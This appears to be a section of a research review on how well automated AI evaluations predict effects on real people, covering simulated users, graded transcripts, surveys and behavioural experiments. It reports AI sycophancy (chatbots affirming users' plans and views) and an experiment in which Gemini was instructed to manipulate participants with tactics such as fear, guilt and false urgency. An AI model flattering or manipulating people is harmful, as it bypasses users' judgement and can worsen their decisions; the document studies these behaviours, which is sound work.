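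This evidence is weaker than the title may suggest. About 50 people compared the versions of each base model, so the study could have missed a modest preference. They also ranked replies, which doesn't show whether anyone felt better or solved the problem. No real people took part in the maths or coding tasks, where guessing a user's meaning might have mattered most. Gong and colleagues do show that we can't assume users will notice a better conversation just because a model scores higher on story questions.

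### A test that would settle it

Researchers could settle much of this by scoring many models alone and with people, on the same tasks and with the same graders, and reporting the correlation. Merali's experiment comes closest, but it covers a few tasks in three professions. If r is the true correlation across models, the number of models needed to detect it is approximately:

n = ((z_{α/2} + z_β) / arctanh(r))² + 3

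Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between models' solo scores and people's results with them would take about 29 models, at a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power. With Merali's 13 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.82, so solo scores could be anything from useless to very good predictors. A study of 29 models with 50 people each would need 1,450 people, not many more than the medical trial recruited.

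The researchers would also have to allow for noise, because unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of solo scores × reliability of assisted scores)

If the true correlation between solo and assisted scores were 0.8, and their reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, the observed correlation would be only 0.54. Assisted scores are likely to be noisier, so each model would need enough users for its average to be stable.

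Developers most need to know when they can rely on solo scores, and a single correlation over all tasks would hide that. The results so far suggest that solo scores should predict users' results best when people can give the model the whole task, such as a text to translate, and worst when they have to work out what to tell it, such as when they ask about a headache. Reporting the correlation separately for each kind of task would test this. Researchers should also report how many points users gain for each extra point in the solo score, because even with a perfect correlation, a model that scores 25 points higher than another on its own could raise its users' scores by only 5 points more.

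## Can simulated users and graded transcripts replace people?

In an automated interaction evaluation, a language model replaces the user, and a grade on the transcript replaces a measurement of the conversation's effect on a person. Either substitution can fail while the other works. A simulated teenager might write as real teenagers do, while the grader penalises pet names that do them no harm. Or the grader might look for behaviour that is harmful, but the simulated teenager might provoke it in ways that real teenagers rarely would.

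### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compares simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. In each task, a customer wants something from an airline or a shop, such as a refund, and the agent has to help without breaking company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers instead had 451 people in the United States play the customer, collecting three conversations for each of 165 tasks, and then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

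The researchers summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour: communication style (such as length and politeness), information pattern (how much the user reveals and when), clarification (questions and expressions of doubt) and error reaction (frustration, accusations and changes of approach). Each is an average of several Dice scores, which compare the simulated rate of some behaviour, M, with the human rate, H:

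Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 10% of people's messages express doubt but only 4% of the simulator's do, the score is 100 × 2 × 4 / 14, or about 57. The score would also be about 57 if the simulator's rate were 25%, because it depends only on the ratio between the two rates. The score therefore doesn't show whether simulated users do something too rarely or too often.

The fifth score compares outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, measure the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users in each band, and subtract the average gap from 100. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The table shows the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, alongside the scores people got when the researchers compared them with one another.

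| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style and ratings account for about two thirds of the difference in the index. Some of the style gap may not matter much. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put a dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people. The resulting Dice score is about 6, but dashes probably make little difference to a customer-service agent. Developers will learn more from the scores for each part of the index, which Zhou and colleagues also report, than from the total score.

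A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

### Easier customers and kinder reviewers

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and took eight messages to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three messages. Across all the tasks, 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Polite phrases appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's.

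The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. An agent that never faces a vague or impatient customer has an easier job, so a company that relied on the simulated score would overestimate how well the agent would do with real customers.

Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the same conversations as the human participants. Its average rating for how humanlike the agent felt was 1.11 steps higher than theirs on a three-step scale. Its overall score was also about 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale, though it rated task completion slightly lower.

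τ-bench has its own automatic score, which checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state, and this didn't match people's views either. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. They weren't necessarily right, since a customer may be pleased with an agent that broke a policy. But a database check can't tell a developer how customers felt.

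The study's participants acted out someone else's problem, so they may have been more patient than a customer with money at stake. The researchers also discarded conversations in which GPT-5 flagged a participant for playing the role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to reject careless or abrupt people, the true gap between simulated and real users is larger than the study suggests.

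Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, which was an improvement, but it expressed doubt in 13% of messages, compared with 7% before and 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

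### Missing the variety of real users

A Dice score compares averages, so a simulator can score perfectly without resembling any real user. Suppose half of real users write 5-word messages and half write 45-word ones. A simulator that always writes 25 words matches the average exactly, but it doesn't test how an assistant responds to either group.

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical-advice trial with language models playing the patients. They ran ten simulated conversations for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

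The simulated patients also outperformed real people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while fewer than 34.5% of the real participants with a chatbot did. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better at choosing the level of care, and no better at naming conditions. These estimates have wide margins of error because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give a developer little reason to trust the simulation.

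Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured variety directly in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 10,000 real conversations with chatbots, half about coding and half about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real and simulated users in each.

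They expressed the difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and rises as they differ more. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator for each task differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest on coding, reproduced requests for alternatives and corrections of errors fairly well, but it rarely produced curt messages or blunt orders, and it greeted and thanked too often.

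Mixing two simulators can help a little. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for some conversations and GPT-5.4 for others reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. But many simulators behave alike, so if five of them give a developer the same result, they may all be making the same error. *Wrong Together* (2026) distinguishes agreement from validity in this way, and adds that researchers must also check any correction to simulated results against human evidence.

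### Better results with profiles and real training data

The most encouraging evidence comes from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine AI models on a maths problem or a document such as an email, then rated the AI. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, and another model rated the AI in the simulated conversations.

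With a basic prompt, the simulated and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a profile of each user, including what the student already understood, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70, and the simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

These correlations cover 27 groups of conversations, such as one model's conversations about the hardest problems. If the groups were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation would run from about 0.55 to 0.89. The larger problem is that Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the real conversation the simulator was supposed to reproduce. The study shows that a simulator can imitate a user when given a detailed description of them. A developer testing an unreleased model has no real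 conversations with it, and would have to use profiles of users of older models and hope they still apply.

Another approach is to train a model on what real users write. Chatbot developers train their models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play a confused or irritable customer. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that small models trained to simulate customers could seem fairly realistic, while a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low for realism. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, two trained models with only 8 billion parameters did about as well as the best commercial ones. One of them, UserLM-8b, had been trained on some of the data used in the test, so its result may be too favourable.

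The other trained model, humanlm-opinion, came within 0.001 of the best result on coding, but it had the lowest User-Sim Index of all 31 simulators in the customer-service study. Mehri and colleagues gave simulators a general goal, whereas a simulated τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, which is difficult for small models. A simulator that suits one kind of conversation may therefore work poorly in another.

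*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that AI assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when Naous and colleagues replaced ordinary simulators with models trained on real users' messages. The more realistic simulators may have exposed weaknesses that polite ones hid, but the same problem complicates this finding, because an assistant will also do worse if the simulated user loses track of its goal. In the customer-service study, the agent succeeded less often with each of the four trained simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following by the simulators. A lower score isn't evidence of realism unless researchers have checked the conversations.

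Those checks need to cover each conversation as well as the averages. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) points out that a simulator could score well on average for both staying on task and sounding natural even if every conversation did only one of the two, which would leave no conversation usable.

### Do simulated users react as people do?

A developer who accepts that simulated users are too polite might still use them to compare two versions of a model, assuming that the politeness helps both equally. The comparison works only if simulated users respond to the difference between the versions as people would.

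*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one from a simulator. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, acting as the simulator, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. If a developer made a model more argumentative, real users would probably object more often, but this simulator might show no change.

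Luna's replies seemed to depend on whether the assistant was right. After the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16% of the time when a model judge considered the assistant's position correct and 58% when the judge considered it wrong. In one conversation, a user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer would never see anything fall in. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

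This is a serious flaw in a test of sycophancy, where the simulated user is supposed to defend a false belief. If the user drops the belief as soon as the assistant endorses it, the test is weak evidence of how the assistant would treat someone who really held it.

Other simulators did better. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. Both rates were far higher than people's, but the difference of about 20 points was closer to the human difference of 12 than Luna's was. A simulator can therefore get the average rate wrong while getting the difference between challenges and endorsements roughly right, or the reverse. The evidence is limited because a language model labelled all the reactions and the assistants' challenges weren't randomly assigned. Huang recommends checking each simulator separately, and the contrast between Luna and Opus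 supports this.

### Humanlike wording and how people see an AI

Even a perfect simulated user would not show whether the graded behaviour affects real people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), the AnthroBench paper, examines this question for humanlike behaviour. It describes 14 behaviours, including expressing empathy, claiming to have feelings and claiming to have a body. A simulated user has 960 five-turn conversations with each model, and three model judges look for the behaviours in the tested model's replies.

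The researchers then wrote two sets of instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one that made it score high on the test and one that made it score low. They randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one version or the other for 10 to 20 minutes. People who talked to the high-scoring version rated it more humanlike, at 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for the low-scoring version.

The researchers also asked people to describe the chatbot in a short paragraph, and measured how far the wording treated it as a person. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but tiny. Going by the reported test statistic, if you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the high-scoring version would have described the chatbot as more humanlike about 52% of the time. For the ratings, the figure was about 71%.

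So a large difference in the automatic score corresponds to a difference in how people see the AI, at least when they are asked directly. But the experiment compared two deliberate extremes, and the four ordinary models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had similar profiles. It is unknown whether people would notice the differences between those four. The instructions also changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Thinking of a chatbot as humanlike isn't harmful in itself, so a developer worried about dependence would need to measure dependence too.

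### Manipulative wording and changed minds

Google DeepMind has tested a more worrying behaviour, harmful manipulation, on a much larger scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Each participant gave an opinion, then either discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards that favoured one side. In both AI conditions, the researchers gave the model the hidden aim of changing the person's mind. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in the other. Afterwards, they asked for the person's opinion again and offered a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, people could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to an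 organisation they believed was real.

A model judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the AI to manipulate people and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Both versions of the AI changed more opinions than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign petitions. But the researchers found no significant difference in these outcomes between the two versions, even though one used the tactics more than three times as often.

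The results were less uniform on the other topics. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their views about supplements. The judge didn't grade those conversations, so these results can't show whether using tactics more often caused these effects.

Individual tactics were no more reliable as predictors. In the policy conversations, people were more likely to change their beliefs when the model had disparaged some other group or made them doubt their surroundings, and less likely when it had appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. A model may also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked slightly.

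The manipulative wording that the judge counted therefore did not consistently predict changed beliefs or actions. The count is still useful because, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, whether or not it succeeds, and grading transcripts is the right way to look for that. The outcomes they measured also include changes of mind caused by honest argument, so a model could score high on persuasion without manipulating anybody. A developer who wants to know both how a model behaves and how it affects people has to measure both.

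The study's researchers also generated policy conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often in these than it had with real people. A fully automated test might therefore have overestimated how often the model manipulates people, and it would not have measured how many people changed their minds.

A developer also can't check the link between conduct and effects once and assume it holds everywhere. The outcomes differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, with 22 of 24 comparisons between them significant.

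### When the grader knows who is asking

A transcript doesn't contain everything that makes advice safe or dangerous. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends a moderate calorie deficit. This is ordinary advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. If neither of them mentions their history, their transcripts can be identical.

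Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Safe for Whom?* to introduce a test of how much a grader's knowledge of the user matters. They put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without knowing who had asked and then with a profile of the user. People with professional experience in health or finance wrote the profiles. The table gives the average across the three models.

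| What the judge knew | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User has low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User has medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User has high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The answers were the same in every row, but the judge rated them about two points lower for the most vulnerable users, "somewhat unsafe" instead of "safe". The order of the models barely changed, with GPT-5 first or joint first in every row and Claude Sonnet 4 last. A developer choosing between the three would have made the same choice without the profiles. But if the judge's ratings are right, the developer would have been wrong to call any of them safe for everyone.

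Users could solve part of the problem by explaining their situation. The models' answers improved when the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from about 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the rating from a judge who knew nothing about the users.

All these ratings came from a language model, and Kempermann and colleagues didn't check them against experts. The judge may have marked answers down simply because a profile listed many problems. The study is good evidence that a safety grade depends on the information the grader has, but it doesn't establish which grade is correct or whether the advice would have hurt anyone. It still gives a reason to provide judges with the user's background. ImpactBench's judge, for instance, is given only the conversation, so it can't account for a risk that the simulated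 user never mentions.

### What developers can automate

Simulated users are good for finding failures. If a simulated student persuades a model to write an entire essay, the developer can read the transcript and decide whether that is acceptable, even if the student was unrealistic. But the developer won't know how often real students would get the same result. A good score is weaker evidence than a failure, because an overly cooperative simulated user may never create the situation in which the model fails.

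Simulated users can also help developers compare many versions of a model, if people check some of the results. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes every subject area and both easy and hard cases. The developer would then report whether the versions ranked the same with people as with simulators. Anyone who uses human conversations to improve a simulator should test it on a separate set, because it may only have learned to imitate the people in the first set.

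Running the human check once is not enough to correct all later scores, because simulated users inflate some agents' scores more than others. In the customer-service study, the most favourable simulators raised the agent's success rate by about 14 points. But simulated customers volunteer information, which helps an agent that rarely asks questions more than one that asks good questions. Subtracting 14 points from every new agent's score would therefore correct too little for the first agent and too much for the second.

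A claim that a model makes people dependent, or changes their beliefs, needs an experiment with people. Developers could randomly assign people to versions of a model that show some behaviour to a low, medium or high degree, and measure dependence or belief change directly. The medium level is needed to show whether the modest differences between real products matter. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied how relationship-seeking a model was, comes close to this design. Developers could then screen new models for the behaviour, and repeat the experiment only when they had reason to think the behaviour's effect had changed, for example because the product had reached a new country or a more vulnerable group of users.

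## Do people's own reports match their behaviour?

Asking people is the cheapest way to learn how an AI system affects them, and the only direct way to learn what they feel. A researcher can count the messages someone sends to a companion app, but has to ask whether that person feels lonely.

The answers can mislead, though. Participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, especially if they can guess what the study is comparing. They may not know the answer, for instance when asked how long a job would have taken without AI. They may also like a chatbot simply because it flattered them. Several recent experiments recorded both ratings and behaviour, so the two can be compared directly.

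### A trusted adviser and unchanged donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, 144 people discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, 150 discussed it with another participant, and 129 got no advice. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, so generosity had a possible cost. (The full sample of 572 also includes the human advisers.)

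People rated the AI much more highly than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations both for how trustworthy the adviser seemed and for how convincing the advice was. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly between people who received AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30) and no advice (£30.40).

This isn't good evidence that the AI had no effect. People who got AI advice donated £4.60 less on average than people who got none, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more. A £10 drop would be a third of the control group's average donation. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no difference predicted the data 2.4 times as well as the alternative when they compared AI advice with no advice, which is weak support,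 and 5.2 times as well when they compared AI advice with human advice, which is moderate support.

The ratings and the donations don't necessarily conflict. When advisers named an amount, the AI and the humans suggested similar ones, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. The AI also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who finds an adviser convincing has no reason to change a plan that the adviser supports, so donations were a poor test of whether people believed the AI. Testing the model alone would also have been misleading, because it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when the researchers asked it directly to split the money.

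The human advisers also set a low standard. They wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a person. The main results were the same among those who did believe it. Still, people's preference for ChatGPT over a brief chat with a stranger doesn't show that they would prefer it to a well-informed friend.

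People's behaviour did change when an adviser argued against their answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In an experiment with 263 decision-makers, AI advisers won agreement in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%. People also rated the AI as more persuasive and reliable, so their ratings matched their behaviour.

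Reports and behaviour matched less well in another of the experiments, where some people had an AI adviser that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the right answer after each question, they followed this adviser on only 21% of final questions, compared with 67% for an adviser that had been right until then. When they never learned the right answers, the figures were 48% and 38%, which is not a significant difference. People who never learned the answers still rated the misleading adviser as more deceptive, so they seem to have had some suspicion that they didn't act on.

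Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and people can have either one without the other. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. General questions about trust seem especially unhelpful, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's overall tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI.

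### Developers' estimates of their own speed

The best-known mismatch between perception and measurement comes from METR's first trial with software developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but after the trial the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

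The slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025, so it is now dated. The error in the developers' estimates is more relevant to anyone designing a survey, because the "measured" times were self-reports too. Developers logged how long they spent on each task, and the researchers had screen recordings to check how they worked. To estimate AI's effect, the developers had to compare their work with what would have happened without AI, which they never saw for the same task. People can be reasonably good at reporting on a task they have just finished and still be poor at making that comparison.

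METR's follow-up included ten developers from the original trial, who took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers in the follow-up withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR also had a new problem with the time logs, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken them.

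Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might build a data dashboard much faster than usual, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

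METR suspects that even the value estimates are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

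A developer's report can also be accurate but incomplete. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the software company Faros AI's activity records for 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. A developer could truthfully report finishing more work without mentioning that colleagues spent longer checking it. These records can't show whether AI caused the extra bugs.

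### The weight of advice

When answers are numbers, a researcher who records them before and after the advice can also measure how far each person moved towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone estimates that a journey will take 40 minutes, an AI says 60, and the person settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so they moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

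Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the adviser is. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate final answers is:

best weight = σ²(person) / (σ²(person) + σ²(AI))

Here σ is the typical size of the person's or the AI's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8, so a person who uses 0.75 is close to ideal. If the AI's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 0.2, and that same person relies on the AI far too much.

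People usually give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people favoured their own judgement even after the researchers had told them how accurate both they and the adviser were, so not knowing the adviser's accuracy doesn't fully explain why they underweight advice.

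The formula becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If a person says 40, the AI says 41 and the person changes to 43, the weight is 3. In one analysis, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the advice and the first answer differ by less than five units, and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. This limit also hides people who move away from the advice. Someone who moves from 40 to 35 after the AI says 60 has a weight of −0.25, which becomes 0. The paper's main analysis instead fits a single weight to all the cases, which gives large gaps more influence, so a gap of 20 counts 16 times as much as a gap of 5.

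### Good and bad reliance among physicians

When people choose between fixed options, researchers can count how often they switch to a right or wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources and could change their own answer. This produced 736 pairs of decisions.

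Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The cases where either the physician or the AI was right, but not both, are the most informative about reliance:

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | What physicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 switched to the right answer (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 kept the right answer (64.6%) |

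Physicians missed about a third of their chances to benefit from the AI and gave in to about a third of its harmful suggestions. Under the narrow definition, the overreliance rate was 35% (17 of 48). The overall improvement in accuracy hides this because the AI was right in about 87.5% of cases. Physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time, but they would also have accepted all its errors.

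Physicians also judged whether each source passage supported the AI's answer, and these judgements were closely linked to what they did next. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, 76.9% switched if they thought at least one passage supported the AI, compared with 34.0% if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, 8 of 23 kept their answer if they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't. Answers to a question about a particular piece of evidence, asked just before the decision, predicted behaviour much better than answers to general questions about trust have.

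This doesn't prove that the passages changed the physicians' minds. The researchers didn't vary the passages at random, and physicians who already doubted their answers may have read the sources more generously. The study also had no control group that reconsidered the questions without AI, so we can't tell how often physicians change their answers for other reasons. This gap matters because in 6 of the 23 cases where a physician changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the AI seems to have agreed with the original answer.

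### Flattery, approval and real choices

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest reason to distrust approval ratings. In one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their actions or didn't. People with the affirming AI rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. On a seven-point scale, they were also about 1 point more certain that they had been in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

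Willingness to apologise is itself a self-report, and the researchers didn't find out whether anybody apologised. The study also had no group without AI, so the other AI may have caused part of the difference by making people more willing to make amends.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured choices, most with money at stake. They recruited 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum or how much to share with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more supportive.

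Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the way the user was leaning. It still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The ordinary chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more supportive version, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, had no detectable effect on the gap between people with opposite leanings.

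People didn't prefer the more supportive version either. They rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though the last difference was only marginally significant. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared an AI that endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do with a less agreeable one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary level of flattery with a higher one.

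*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the very flattering version 8.7%. In two studies, about 400 people discussed policy with the model or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the unmodified one.

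Naveed and Fain found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails, which a language model graded. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. Together, the three experiments suggest that making a chatbot less agreeable than people are used to lowers approval, while making it more agreeable raises approval little or not at all. A developer who reduces flattery should therefore expect worse ratings at first, even if users' decisions are as good or better.

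### Votes between two answers

Preference leaderboards such as LMArena collect approval on a very large scale. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes then produce a score, R, for each model. In a common version of the formula, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. With enough votes, a leaderboard can reliably rank two models that most visitors would find about equally good.

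The votes are good evidence of which answers visitors like when they first read them. Visitors ask their own questions, and they can't vote for a favourite company because they don't know which model is which. The votes are useful for measuring qualities that a reader can judge immediately, such as clarity and tone. They are much less useful for medical advice, where visitors may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

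Votes also don't measure what happens later. Suppose someone asks two models whether to confront a friend. One reply supports the person's view that the friend behaved badly, and the other brings up how the friend might see it. The vote shows which reply the person preferred, but the friendship may depend on which one they followed. Because every vote only compares replies from models, a model can also top the leaderboard even if people would have been better off without AI.

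Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment resembling a longer version of such a vote, in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Leaderboard operators could learn more by asking voters for a reason, or by asking separately which answer they enjoyed and which they would act on.

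### Choosing a measure for the claim

Self-reports should carry the most weight for claims about feelings, provided researchers have validated the scale. Behaviour is only indirect evidence, since someone may use a companion app less because they feel better or because they are too depressed to use it. Self-reports are also reasonable for recent, concrete details, such as how long a task took, if people record them at the time and someone checks a sample.

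People's estimates of what AI has changed deserve much less trust, no matter how many people answer the survey. To measure such changes, researchers need a comparison with people who don't use AI or tasks done without it. To measure reliance on AI advice, they need people's answers from before and after the advice, enough wrong advice to show whether people resist it, and a comparison group that reconsiders its answers without advice.

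Behaviour should take priority over people's own reports only when it would change if the claim were true. Donations failed this test as a measure of trust because the advisers mostly supported what people already planned to do. People's answers to questions on which the adviser disagreed with them were a better measure.

Researchers can also make a survey answer more like behaviour by attaching a consequence to it. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests repeating the question with some chance of taking the tools away. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar when they asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot again. They carried out the choice for only 1% of participants, but nobody knew who would be selected, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

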